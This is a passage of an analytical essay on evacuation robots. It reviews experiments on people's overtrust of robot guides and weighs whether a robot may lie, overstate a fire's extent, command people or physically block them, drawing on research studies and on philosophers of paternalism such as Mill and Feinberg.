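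A 2023 experiment by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, *Lying About Lying*, is unusually close to the fire scene. Participants drove a simulated car to take a dying friend to hospital, and a robot assistant told them to keep their speed down, falsely claiming that there were police ahead. Afterwards the robot apologised in various ways, and no apology fully restored people's trust. A plain "I'm sorry" that didn't admit to lying worked better than apologies that did. People probably took the false warning for a malfunction, in which case the robot kept more of their trust by misleading them again.

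Even an open trick can make people trust a robot less. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot handed things over either directly or in the teasing way of a Turkish ice cream seller, who offers the cone and then pulls it away. People enjoyed the teasing more and found the robot slightly more competent, but they rated it as less reliable, less benevolent and less safe. An evacuation robot needs people to see it as all three. Lost trust is also hard to repair. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot let people down three times and then tried apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of them fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. This result may not apply to a robot that misleads someone during a fire, because the failures in the experiment weren't necessarily lies and a visitor won't meet the robot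 three times in one fire.

Besides the damage to trust, another argument against lying is that the deceiver may be wrong. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe this as the main worry of those who reject lies for the greater good. A robot would have to be very competent, and very sure of the consequences, before its lie was safe. Honest speakers make mistakes too. Wagner recalls in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that during the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, public announcements told people who were evacuating to return to their desks. The announcers presumably believed they were helping. But a lie makes the speaker's mistake harder to escape. If smoke has reached the southern stairs, a visitor who believes the robot's lie that the north exit is locked may go on into the smoke because she thinks she has no alternative.

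Doctors also have an excuse for concealment that robots usually lack. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe treatment as a kind of show in which patients know their part and expect to regain their independence when they recover. The doctor conceals something now to help bring that about. People generally have no such understanding with a machine. The robot in the hall could imitate it by telling the visitor the truth as soon as she was outside. She could then correct her beliefs about the north exit and complain to the building's operator. An operator who forbade this for fear that people would stop believing the robot would be conceding most of Bok's argument.

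These objections don't rule out every lie. Cruz and colleagues cite Sharkey and Sharkey, who hold that deception by a robot is never acceptable, but that rule would forbid a lie even if it were the only way to stop somebody from walking into a fire. The objections do mean that the robot has to be right about the danger, right about the person and right that the truth would fail, and that the good the lie does must outweigh the damage to trust. Roboticists are still looking for the limits. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), a workshop at a robotics conference, aimed to find deceptive behaviours that respect people's autonomy, especially that of patients, children and older people.

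### Do people panic when they hear the truth?

A lie is easiest to defend if the truth wouldn't work. Research on emergencies gives little support to the common assumption that the truth wouldn't work in a fire because frightened people panic. In *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency: Why Not Tell People The Truth?* (1991), Proulx and Sime examined how well the communication system of the underground railway in Newcastle, England, would work in an evacuation. When there was only an alarm bell, passengers were slow to leave a station or didn't leave at all. They left much faster when live announcements told them what was happening and where to go.

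The experiment didn't compare a true message with an equally detailed false one, so we can't credit all of the improvement to honesty. Clear instructions must have helped too. But the experiment counts against the idea that officials should keep people calm by keeping them ignorant, because the passengers who knew least were most at risk of staying where they were.

Research on other hazards supports this. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews how people respond to warnings of a nuclear power plant accident and finds strong evidence that whether they protect themselves depends on what the warning says and how it reaches them. *Sociotechnical communication in an underground mine fire* (Mallett, Vaught and Brnich, 1993) uses interviews with coal miners who had escaped a major fire to identify where they had trouble interpreting and responding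 to warnings. It concludes that a few fairly simple design principles would have made the warnings more effective. *The Panic Myth, Part I* (McCaffrey) praises Australian fire warnings for their frankness. Officials told people in advance that roads might close, and even that it might be too late to leave, without assuming that people would panic.

So when a robot fails to persuade people with the truth, its designer should first suspect the wording. The visitor who doesn't know where Conference Room 3 is needs a better description of the place, and a lie would only hide how poor the robot's description was. Some people will still understand a true warning and ignore it, and a lie might work better on them. But that lie would override a decision they had made, and fear of panic doesn't help justify doing that.

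### The second listener

Most objections to lying also apply to overstatement, but less strongly. If a robot says "The centre hallway is on fire" when only one of the hallway's three cells is burning, it is still warning of a real danger. A visitor who later sees the hallway will find a fire there and may not feel deceived. But the false part of the message can still do serious harm to somebody else.

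In the small building, the fire is in the third hallway cell, and the safe exit is nine steps from the visitor in the other direction. Suppose her colleague is in a room off the second hallway cell and hears the robot through the door. His only safe way out is through the second and first cells to the visitor, then on to the safe exit. That takes 3 + 9 = 12 steps, so it is worth 100 − 12 = 88 points. He could also wait for the firefighters, which he guesses would take as long as sixty steps, so he values waiting at 40 points. He is wrong, because the fire will reach his room before they do.

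The table shows what each of them would conclude from three possible messages. For the second message, we assume the colleague thinks the fire is equally likely to be in each of the three cells.

| Message | Visitor's value for the short route | Colleague's value for leaving | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The centre hallway is on fire." | −204 | −112 | She takes the safe exit, he waits |
| "There is fire in the centre hallway." | −4 | 21 | She takes the safe exit, he waits |
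| "The north end of the centre hallway is on fire." | −4 | 88 | Both take the safe exit |

All three messages save the visitor, because the safe route is worth 91 points to her, but only the most precise one saves her colleague. He dies if the robot uses the overstatement, which is only four words shorter than the precise message.

The second message is true and only one word longer than the overstatement. In the model, it doesn't get him out either. But unlike the overstatement, which makes him think he knows exactly where the fire is, it leaves him aware that he doesn't, so he has a reason to open the door and look.

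The same falsehood affects a visitor who wants to fetch her colleague. She could walk through the two clear cells to his room, bring him back and leave by the safe exit in 15 steps. If reaching him is worth 150 points to her, as before, the trip is worth 100 + 150 − 15 = 235 points. After the overstatement, she thinks it would take her through burning cells four times, so she subtracts 400 points, gets −165 and leaves without him. The robot has made a decision about his life for her, without any information about him.

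The visitor's own good can't justify this harm, because it falls on her colleague. Any number of people may hear a message in a corridor, whereas a benevolent lie in medicine involves a single patient. SPEAR could take the colleague into account if a designer added his route to the one it already protects. The short phrase would then cover two protected cells and its cost would rise from 6 to 2,006, while the cost of the precise phrase would stay at 10. But a robot will rarely detect everyone who can hear it. The penalty for false descriptions suggested earlier is safer, since it protects people the robot hasn't detected.

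### A lie, a simplification or a safety margin?

In a 2021 article on how evacuation robots should work, Wagner distinguishes withholding information from making it up. First responders may decide not to tell someone that a loved one has died if they think the news would distract her or stop her from leaving. He thinks future robots may have to do the same. He also accepts a robot that acts with authority and demands that people leave. But he considers threats, and the general use of "deception, exaggeration, or lies" to make people comply, likely unethical.

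He gives little argument for this line, and silence isn't always the milder choice. Suppose the visitor's colleague has already died in the corridor and she is on her way to find him. She needs the terrible news, because without it she will walk into the fire for no reason. If she is already walking south and hasn't asked about him, the robot can reasonably wait until she is outside to tell her, since the news wouldn't help her choose a route. If she asks directly, an evasive answer may well leave her with a false belief, so the robot would have to say something like "I can't talk about that now. Please keep moving."

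Wagner objects to exaggeration as a way to gain compliance. His objection doesn't seem to apply to SPEAR, which overstates for brevity or because it has no better phrase. But a robot that chose the false phrase because the true danger wouldn't frighten the visitor enough would be doing what Wagner rejects. The two robots might say the same words, so an inspector would have to look at how each one chose them.

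Whether the overstatement is a lie also depends on what people take it to mean. In ordinary English, a building is on fire when one room is burning. Someone who hears that the hallway is on fire may think only that she should keep out of it. SPEAR's calculation assumes that she believes every cell is burning, and if she doesn't, the sentence deceives her less than the calculation implies. "The north half of the building is on fire" is harder to excuse, because "half" sounds like a measurement. Designers could settle the matter by playing each message to people and asking them to mark on a floor plan where they think the fire is.

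If the marks cover places that the robot knows to be clear, the robot is telling people something that its own map contradicts, and they believe it. This fits the usual idea of a lie quite well, even though the robot bears no ill will and the false part does not help persuade the visitor. Calling it a simplification is fair only if the missing detail makes no difference to anyone likely to act on the message. The detail may not matter to the visitor as she walks south, but it matters a great deal to her colleague. The searchers' true summary, that two parts of the floor have no connection, is a better simplification because nobody who relies on it will believe anything false.

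A defender of SPEAR could say that overstating the danger provides a safety margin, because fire spreads, sensors make errors, and the second hallway cell may be burning a minute from now. Public health advice seems to support this. In *Don't Over Reassure*, the Northwest Center for Public Health Practice recommends erring on the side of caution in an emergency, because people forgive an early damage estimate more easily if it later goes down than if it goes up.

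This is a good reason to warn people away from more than the burning cell, but it doesn't fit what SPEAR does, because the size of SPEAR's margin depends on its vocabulary. The robot adds two clear cells if the phrase it chooses covers three, and thirty-nine if the phrase covers forty. The same fire in a building with different room names would get a different margin. A real safety margin would depend on how fast the fire was likely to spread and how accurate the sensors were. The advice on caution also applies to estimates that officials are unsure of, not to announcing a fire in a place they know to be clear.

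A robot can include a margin without saying anything false. If it says "Keep out of the centre hallway. The fire at the north end may spread", the visitor knows what to avoid and why, and her colleague can work out that he should leave quickly. The building's operator can also explain the policy beforehand, such as with a notice at reception saying that robots warn people away from both a fire and the area around it. Guidance from ORAU, a consortium of American universities, recommends discussing emergency communication rules with critics and the public while the rules are still in draft. People are more likely to accept the rules in an emergency if they already know them, and the organisation is more likely to follow them.

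In a few cases the robot will have time for only one short phrase, and every phrase it has will describe too large an area as dangerous. Overstating the danger is then easier to defend than lying about the exit, as long as the robot has good reason to think that nobody needs the places it wrongly calls dangerous. The robot should also correct itself afterwards. SPEAR sends only one message, but the visitor will be walking for another nine steps after she turns round, which is long enough for the robot to add that only the far end of the hallway is burning, in case she meets someone on the way who was about to stay put.

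## Do people follow robots in emergencies, even when the robot is wrong?

In two experiments with a real robot and a real alarm, nearly everyone followed the robot, including people who had just watched it lose its way. In computer simulations far fewer people did, especially when a crowd ran the other way. A robot that people follow readily can save the visitor with very few words, but it can also send her into the fire if its sensors are wrong. Researchers use the word overtrust for relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants.

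### Smoke in the hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a mock fire in a real building for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the researchers were studying. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and sometimes steered it into the wrong room, where it circled twice before going to the right one.

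While the volunteers were reading, the researchers filled the hallway they had come through with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Those who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

In the main test, all 26 participants followed the robot, though half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Thirteen people is a small group, and even if only 80% of people would follow a robot that had just got lost, all 13 would do so about one time in twenty. But this result would be very unlikely if the rate were near 50%.

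The robot had made mistakes earlier, but during the emergency it pointed to a real exit. Gizmodo suggested that participants may have expected the robot to know the best way out, for example because the fire was near the door they had come in by. This was a sensible guess, since that hallway was full of smoke. The main test therefore shows that people followed the robot despite its earlier mistakes, but not that they would follow it into danger.

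In one of the follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Of the six participants, two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. The researchers wrote that most people did not leave safely the way they had come in. That is true of four of the six, but only two of those four went where the robot pointed. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

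Across all the tests, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit, according to Robinette in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Subtracting the main test and the dark-room test leaves ten people in the other follow-up tests, nine of whom followed the robot. Several volunteers followed it even though it had stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher had told them it had broken down.

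So people were much less willing to follow the robot when they could see it was making a mistake. The visitor might not be able to see that. If smoke had reached the southern stairs, the robot's directions would look reasonable until she opened the stairwell door.

### Fewer people follow on a screen

In an online study, many people stopped using a robot guide after it made a single mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one wandered for 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

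In one version, the program told 129 participants that they would survive only if they got out within a minute. About 70% chose the robot for the first maze, but many who explained their choice said they would not trust a machine with their lives. For the second maze, 29 of the 30 people who had followed a good robot chose it again, compared with 31 of the 60 who had followed a bad one. How the robot had failed made little difference.

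*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) tested whether people would follow a robot when a crowd ran the other way. Nayyar and Wagner recruited 480 people online and divided them among eight versions of a simulated office emergency. A robot first led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a pointless figure of eight. Then an alert appeared with a 40-second countdown, and the robot directed the person to the right. In half of the versions, a group of computer-controlled people ran to the left.

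Robots guided people in one of two ways. In "shepherding", a single robot led the person all the way and stopped or came back if they fell behind. In a "handoff", a robot outside the meeting room pointed down the corridor to a second robot, which pointed to a third. The table shows the share of people who went where the robots directed them.

| What people had seen | Shepherding | Handoff |
|---|---|---|
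| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 12% | 3% |

With about 60 people in each group, the drop from 75% to 60% could be chance, but the drop from 45% to 12% is too large for that. The robot's earlier mistake apparently had a much larger effect when people had somebody else to follow. This may partly explain the 2016 result, because the volunteers who had seen the robot get lost had no crowd to join.

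The two exits were out of sight and equally far away, so people lost nothing by ignoring the robot and joining the crowd, and the low figures are not evidence of poor judgment. The robot also could not speak. When Nayyar and colleagues later had it speak and give a reason, more people followed it against the crowd.

### What the 95% measures

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that again took place in a real building. Participants received $50 and knew that they would meet a robot, but not that there would be an alarm. The robot led each of them to a cubicle, where they sat down to read a paper. Four minutes later, a researcher set off the smoke alarms. The robot turned to the door, gestured towards it, and then headed for an exit that was farther away than the entrance and that the participants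 had never used. They were free to leave by the entrance instead.

Nayyar and colleagues report that they tested 112 people and that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage probably excludes six people, because it matches 101 out of 106 but no whole number out of 112. It also combines conditions in which people were alone or in groups and met one robot or several. Of the 14 people who were alone with a single robot that led them all the way, 12 followed it.

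This figure shows that people will take an unfamiliar route when a robot that has served them well offers to lead them. That is good news for the visitor, who is heading for the only exit she knows. The figure doesn't measure overtrust, because in the standard procedure the robot made no mistake, no crowd went the other way, and the exit was real. We also can't credit the robot with the whole 95% without knowing how many people leave, and by which door, when they hear the same alarm without a robot.

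The physical experiment also contradicts the simulation about handoffs. In the online simulation, only 27% of people followed robots that handed them off to another robot, even under the best conditions. The physical experiment included handoffs too, and 95% of all participants followed the robots, so the rate for handoffs is unlikely to have been that low. People also got out faster with several robots than with one.

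### Why do real buildings give higher figures?

These researchers most often cite fear as the explanation. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, warn that a simulation may not produce the same visceral response as a real emergency. Someone who smells smoke may accept the first help offered without weighing the robot's record, as someone at a keyboard can. Georgia Tech's researchers likewise suspect that time pressure led people to see their robot as an authority figure.

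The experiments also presented the choice differently. In the maze study, people chose a guide before the emergency began, after reading that about half of participants survived without one. In the real hallway, the robot was already there and pointing when people had to act. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, at least for nearby robots, because Wagner reports that people understood a robot's directions about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person.

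Some of the difference may arise because the physical experiments are unrealistic too. Participants may have reasons to follow the robot that people in a real office fire would not. They know they are in a study, and many probably assume the university will keep them safe. They may also think following the robot is part of the task, since the researchers introduced it and asked them to follow it a few minutes earlier.

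A physical robot does not guarantee that many people will follow, either. Wagner cites a 2015 experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which a real robot shortened a simulated evacuation, though only about 12% of the evacuees followed it. The crowd, the building and the robot's behaviour probably matter at least as much as whether the robot is physically present.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to combine the control of a simulation with some of the fear of a real emergency. Participants meet a real robot in a laboratory, then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the room and the robot. Special shoes let them walk through virtual university buildings. The robot tells them they may leave by any exit and has them choose one for practice. On a later tour, it makes two obvious navigation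 errors.

Then either a gunman enters the building, or a fire fills it with smoke and bystanders collapse. The robot leads participants away from clearly marked exits either way. Wagner and colleagues predicted that most people would still follow it, but they had only begun running the study when they described it. Unlike the 2016 volunteers, participants know they can use any exit and have practised leaving without the robot's help, which removes two excuses for following it. The system also tracks their eyes, so the researchers can distinguish people who saw an exit sign and ignored it from people who never noticed it.

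### Following is not the same as trusting

Wagner (2024) concluded in a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots. A compliance rate alone cannot establish overtrust, because people do what a robot wants for many reasons. *A Matter of Height* (2025) quotes a definition of compliance as doing something because someone asked, when one could have refused. In that experiment, a short or a tall robot came in after participants had finished their work, carrying a tablet that invited them to answer a 300-question survey. Participants could accept out of politeness, without thinking the robot reliable.

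Robinette and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the robot. In a version of the maze study with 106 participants, the reward for a fast escape was a cash bonus instead of survival. Of the 60 people who had followed a bad robot, 42 chose it again. But 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of the 20 said they chose it out of curiosity. When survival was at stake, fewer people used the bad robot again, and about two thirds of those who did said they trusted it. Robinette and colleagues conclude that small cash prizes are a poor substitute for danger in research on trust.

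People also follow robots because they don't know the building. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, had 20 people escape from a simulated school fire with a robot's help. Fifteen said they knew too little about the building or felt too unsure of themselves to do without the robot, and eight said they followed it because they trusted it. Thirteen stopped following as soon as they saw the exit. Relying on a doubtful guide is not overtrust when a person has no idea where to go, because it may be the best choice available.

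Even sincere trust in a robot may have little to do with whether the robot is right. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people and a robot searched an outdoor area, taking turns examining cubes for a symbol. The people then solved puzzles, and the robot recommended an answer to each one before they gave their own. The researcher had warned them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong," summarizes its conclusion. If the same is true in a fire, a shepherding robot may earn people's trust by waiting for those who fall behind, even if it leads them the wrong way.

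The measure of compliance is fairly crude. Nayyar and Wagner classified people by where they ended up, but their recordings show that some first headed towards the robot's exit, then turned and joined the crowd. Wagner adds that people's movements often conflict with what they later say they did.

### How commanding should an evacuation robot be?

Wagner's 2021 article proposes five principles for designers.

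1. Do no harm. A robot must not direct people towards danger, delay them or get in their way. No robot at all is better than one that may add to the risk.
2. Communicate understandably with as many kinds of people as possible. Directions only in English, for example, could lower other people's chances of survival.
3. Be authoritative. The robot may use emergency lights, forceful gestures and commands, and it should not look childish or like an advertisement.
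4. Attract attention, but keep interactions short. The robot should avoid long explanations and question-and-answer sessions, and it should not let people stop to marvel at it.
5. Save as many lives as possible, which in a fire means getting people out fast. In a school shooting, the robot may have to tell people to hide instead.

People now decide for themselves how to respond to an alarm, and according to Wagner, many do nothing because they assume it is false. He therefore accepts robots that order people out, though probably not ones that threaten them. He assumes that the robot is trying to save lives.

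The distinction is plausible, because a firm order conveys how serious the situation is, whereas a threat adds a harm unrelated to the fire. But Wagner's assumption that the robot is trying to save lives is too weak to justify the order. A robot with an outdated map is also trying to save lives, and he notes that it could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. The justification has to come from the robot's reliability, as required by the first principle, which permits robots only where designers can reasonably guarantee that they will do no harm.

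There is also some evidence that authority works badly for robots. *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) reports an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, 32 people aged 18 to 41 took part. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter, with no human in the room. For the other half, it assisted a human experimenter. Each participant had $10, which could grow or shrink during the session. Pepper behaved either like a friend who gave rewards or like an authority who handed out punishments, according to Cosmos' *beware the robot bearing gifts*.

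People resisted the authoritative robot. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may have doubted the robot's right to be in charge, found it domineering or felt it threatened their autonomy. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, men may be more inclined than women to defy authority figures. Saunderson and Nejat recommend that persuasive robots act like peers and offer positive incentives.

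The Pepper experiment does not refute Wagner, because its participants were not in danger and did not need the robot to find a way out. Pepper's punishments also resemble the threats he rejects more than the lights and firm commands he recommends. If anything, the study shows that designers have a practical reason to avoid threats as well as a moral one. It should still worry anyone who wants a robot to shout orders, because the people who most need persuading are those who do not yet believe there is a fire. They are under no more pressure than Pepper's participants were, and may resent the robot in much the same way.

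The evacuation experiments provide little evidence about whether a commanding manner makes people more likely to follow a robot, because they did not compare a robot that gave orders with a polite one. The robot in the 2016 experiment pointed, and any authority it had came from its lights, its label and the situation. In the spoken version of the online simulation, claiming to be an emergency robot worked no better than claiming to know the closest exit.

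If a commanding manner does get more people to follow a robot, it would make the robot's errors more harmful. Suppose 100 people are in a building with one safe exit and one dangerous one. Those who ignore the robot choose the safe exit half the time, and the robot points to the safe exit in 19 fires out of 20.

| Who follows the robot | People safe when it is right | People safe when it is wrong | Average |
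|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people, right or wrong | 80 | 20 | 77 |
| 90 people, right or wrong | 95 | 5 | 90.5 |
| 90 people when it is right, 50 when it is wrong | 95 | 25 | 91.5 |

Raising the number of followers from 60 to 90 saves more people on average, because the robot is right more often than they are. But it also cuts the number of survivors from 20 to 5 in the one fire where the robot is wrong. Since the robot's influence leads everyone to make the same choice, a single wrong sensor reading can kill almost all of them.

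The last row is better than the second because some people notice that the robot is wrong. Hearing a reason helps them notice in a way that a bare order does not, so a designer who makes a robot more commanding has a stronger duty to make it say where the fire is. Wagner's fourth principle allows a short reason, and elsewhere in the article he wants robots that can explain why people should leave and try another explanation if the first one fails.

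Other researchers want robots to lower people's trust when it is undeserved. Ayanna Howard, a co-author of the 2016 experiment, told Georgia Tech Research Institute that robots must be designed to "mitigate that trust when trust is detrimental to the human." Robinette also wants robots to tell people when not to trust them. Such warnings would help with faults the robot can detect, such as a dead sensor, but not when the robot is confidently wrong. In the 2016 experiment, people followed the robot even after a researcher had told them it had broken down, so a warning would have to come during the emergency and be hard to miss.

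### Should robots just keep out of the way?

Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) go further in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, arguing that legal liability and the complicated dynamics of trust largely rule out robots as authoritative guides. They cite the danger that people will follow a malfunctioning robot. Yet more and more buildings will have cleaning and delivery robots in their corridors when an alarm sounds. Zhou and colleagues want these robots to be "passively safe", meaning they disturb the evacuation as little as possible.

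Robots usually stop when they meet a crowd. That is safe enough for one robot, but several stationary robots in a narrow corridor become a barrier. Zhou and colleagues compared stopping with pulling over to the side, driving out in a line along the wall, and taking the shortest way out down the middle. In their virtual hotel, 56 people had to escape through a corridor 2.2 metres wide with four robots in it. For half of the participants, the corridor had niches big enough for a robot to fit in.

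Each participant encountered all four behaviours and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4. Pulling over ranked best, with an average of 1.29, followed by driving along the wall (2.25), stopping (2.91) and taking the shortest way (3.55). In the corridor with niches, the closest people came to a robot that had pulled over averaged 1.66 metres, compared with 0.81 metres in the corridor without them. People felt more delayed by robots that drove along the wall past an empty niche, although their movements were no slower or less direct than in the corridor without niches.

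These results should help anyone who programs a cleaning robot. But the experiment compared only ways for a robot to yield and did not compare them with a robot that showed people the way out, so the results do not support the argument against guiding. The experiment also measured mostly comfort, and each participant was under 35 and alone in the corridor.

A robot that only yields would also have moved into a niche and let the visitor walk towards the fire, which is hard to defend if the robot has the fire's location. Zhou and colleagues object to robots in authoritative roles, and a robot can move aside and still say, "There is a fire at the north end." People might overtrust that warning too, but they could at least check it against what they found in the corridor.

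The opposite worry is that people won't leave at all unless someone presses them. Wagner mentions that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. The 2023 paper on evacuee models cites a psychological model in which about 75% of people do nothing when a disaster starts, because of sensory overload and denial.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a robot should press people to leave when they have a reason to stay. Participants had three minutes to get out of the simulated school. They earned money for every item they collected on the way, but lost all of it if they did not get out in time. One robot headed for the exit from the start and came back only if it lost sight of the person. Hu and colleagues call this "nudging", although it is closer to leading someone than to rearranging their options. The other robot stayed close and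 waited until the person pressed a button to start the evacuation.

In the first round, only 2 of the 20 participants got out in time. Those with the leading robot got closer to the exit and rated their robot more helpful, clearer and more trustworthy. Several people with the waiting robot complained that deciding when to leave added to their stress. In the second round, participants switched robots and had a different route, and 17 of the 20 got out. The leading robot no longer had any advantage, and people liked the waiting one as much or slightly more.

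Escape rates did not differ strongly between the two robots in either round. One failed attempt helped people far more than either robot did, which is a good reason to hold fire drills. The results also suggest that pressure is most useful to newcomers, such as the visitor, while people who know the building and the danger can manage with a robot that waits for them.

Robots could also make inaction worse. Wagner worries that people will wait for a robot, or some sign of one, before leaving. Two of the six people in the dark-room test similarly stood beside a robot that was no help to them. An operator who installs evacuation robots would therefore have to tell everyone in the building not to wait for one.

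## When may a robot block a person?

Blocking doesn't depend on changing a person's beliefs, so it works even on people who wouldn't respond to any message. But it also removes a safeguard against the robot's mistakes. A visitor who notices that the robot is wrong about the fire can ignore its warning and leave, but she can't get through a door it has blocked.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

The debate about using force for a person's own good still starts from an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that an official or anyone else could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river."

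Mill allowed blocking a person only when the harm was certain. If harm was merely possible, he thought only that person could judge whether the risk was worth taking, so others should warn him but not stop him. He made exceptions for children, delirious people and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

These conditions work poorly in a fire. The robot can nearly always say "There is a fire at the north end" before the visitor reaches the door, and its sensors are never certain, so on a strict reading it should only warn her. But few people are calm when an alarm sounds, so a broad reading of the exception for excited people would let the robot block almost everyone.

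The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, asks instead how voluntary the choice is. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt has not chosen to poison himself, so stopping him doesn't overrule any decision he has made. Feinberg would let others stop someone from harming himself if his choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or hold him back briefly to find out whether it is. The officer at the bridge doesn't know whether the man wants to fall. The officer may stop him to find out, but has to let go if the man hears about the danger and still wants to cross.

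This view is called soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also permits interference to protect competent adults from the "harmful consequences even of their fully voluntary choices", as Feinberg put it in a later book. A soft paternalist would let the robot stop the visitor who doesn't know about the fire, but only until she understands the warning.

### The father who goes back

Suppose a father reaches the hall, learns that his daughter is still in a room off the north corridor, and turns back. He has seen the fire, so the robot has nothing new to tell him.

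Feinberg lists five factors in whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve his goal, how much the goal is worth to him, and whether he could reach it in a safer way. The robot may have good estimates of the first two. It may also know whether a firefighter is closer to the girl than her father is. But Feinberg calls the worth of the goal "intimately personal", which makes it hard for an outsider to judge the risk.

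Feinberg is more careful than Mill, whose exception might seem to cover the father because he is in a state of excitement. Feinberg's answer is that an upset person might well do the same thing when calm, and we should presume otherwise only if most calm people would never choose the act. Few calm people would enter a burning corridor to fetch a laptop, so the robot has reason to stop someone who tries. But many calm parents would say they would go back for a child.

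Feinberg later required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse. That is sensible for the laptop. But death is as severe and irreversible as any harm, so when a person risks death, a designer could use this rule to hold back anyone whose voice shook, which would be hard paternalism in practice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* makes a related distinction between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. A "weak" paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A "strong" paternalist might restrain both. The visitor who hasn't heard about the fire is like the man who expects to float. The father has his facts right, so a robot would be justified in holding him back only if he values his daughter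 too much or his own life too little.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, would allow more interference than Mill did. He argues that sensible people know their own weaknesses and might accept some restrictions as a kind of insurance against choices that are dangerous, irreversible or made under great pressure. For example, they might agree to an enforced waiting period before suicide. A parent's choice to go into a fire to reach their children has all three features, but it is hard to believe that most parents would agree in advance to let a machine stop them. Dworkin himself says that we are more reluctant to consent to interference when the disagreement is about values.

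Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks that an absolute ban on hard paternalism is fanaticism, because a slight interference can sometimes do a person enormous good, as with a rule that drivers wear seat belts. This is a strong argument for a door that delays the visitor for ten seconds. It is a much weaker argument for locking the father out, because few choices he ever makes will matter more to him.

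### Danger to other people

Protecting other people isn't paternalism, as Arneson points out, so the robot has a separate reason to hold the door shut if opening it would let smoke into a crowded stairwell. Strict followers of Kant would still object, because they reject force even to prevent harm to others, but few people would agree with them in this case. Mill thought that harm to others could justify interference, but not always, so the designer still has to compare what the people on the stairs stand to lose with what the visitor stands to lose.

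The risk to firefighters who may have to go in after her is a weaker reason. Almost any risk a person takes could burden rescuers, so this argument would permit nearly everything that Mill wanted to forbid. Dworkin calls similar reasoning by the Rhode Island Supreme Court very dubious. The court upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets on the ground that riders without them might become public charges.

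In the father's case, danger to others is a reason both to block him and to let him through. Firefighters may have to rescue him if he goes in, but if the robot saves him by blocking the door, his daughter may die. If the robot has information that a firefighter has already reached her, it should tell him, because that is the one fact likely to stop him.

### Warn or block?

Even where blocking is permissible in principle, it may do more harm than a warning. The two differ only for people who would have ignored the warning. Blocking keeps those people out of the fire if the robot is right, but if the robot is wrong, it keeps them from a safe exit they would have used.

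Let q be the chance that the robot is right, and suppose that entering the danger and being kept from a safe exit are equally harmful. Blocking then does better than warning when

q × (share who ignore a correct warning) > (1 − q) × (share who ignore a wrong warning)

Suppose 5% of people ignore a correct warning and 50% ignore a wrong one, perhaps because they can see that the corridor is clear.

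| Chance that the robot is right | Harm that blocking prevents | Harm that blocking causes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 | Block |
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | Warn |

Blocking and warning do equal harm when the robot is right about 91% of the time. Even a robot that is right 90% of the time would do more harm by blocking than by warning.

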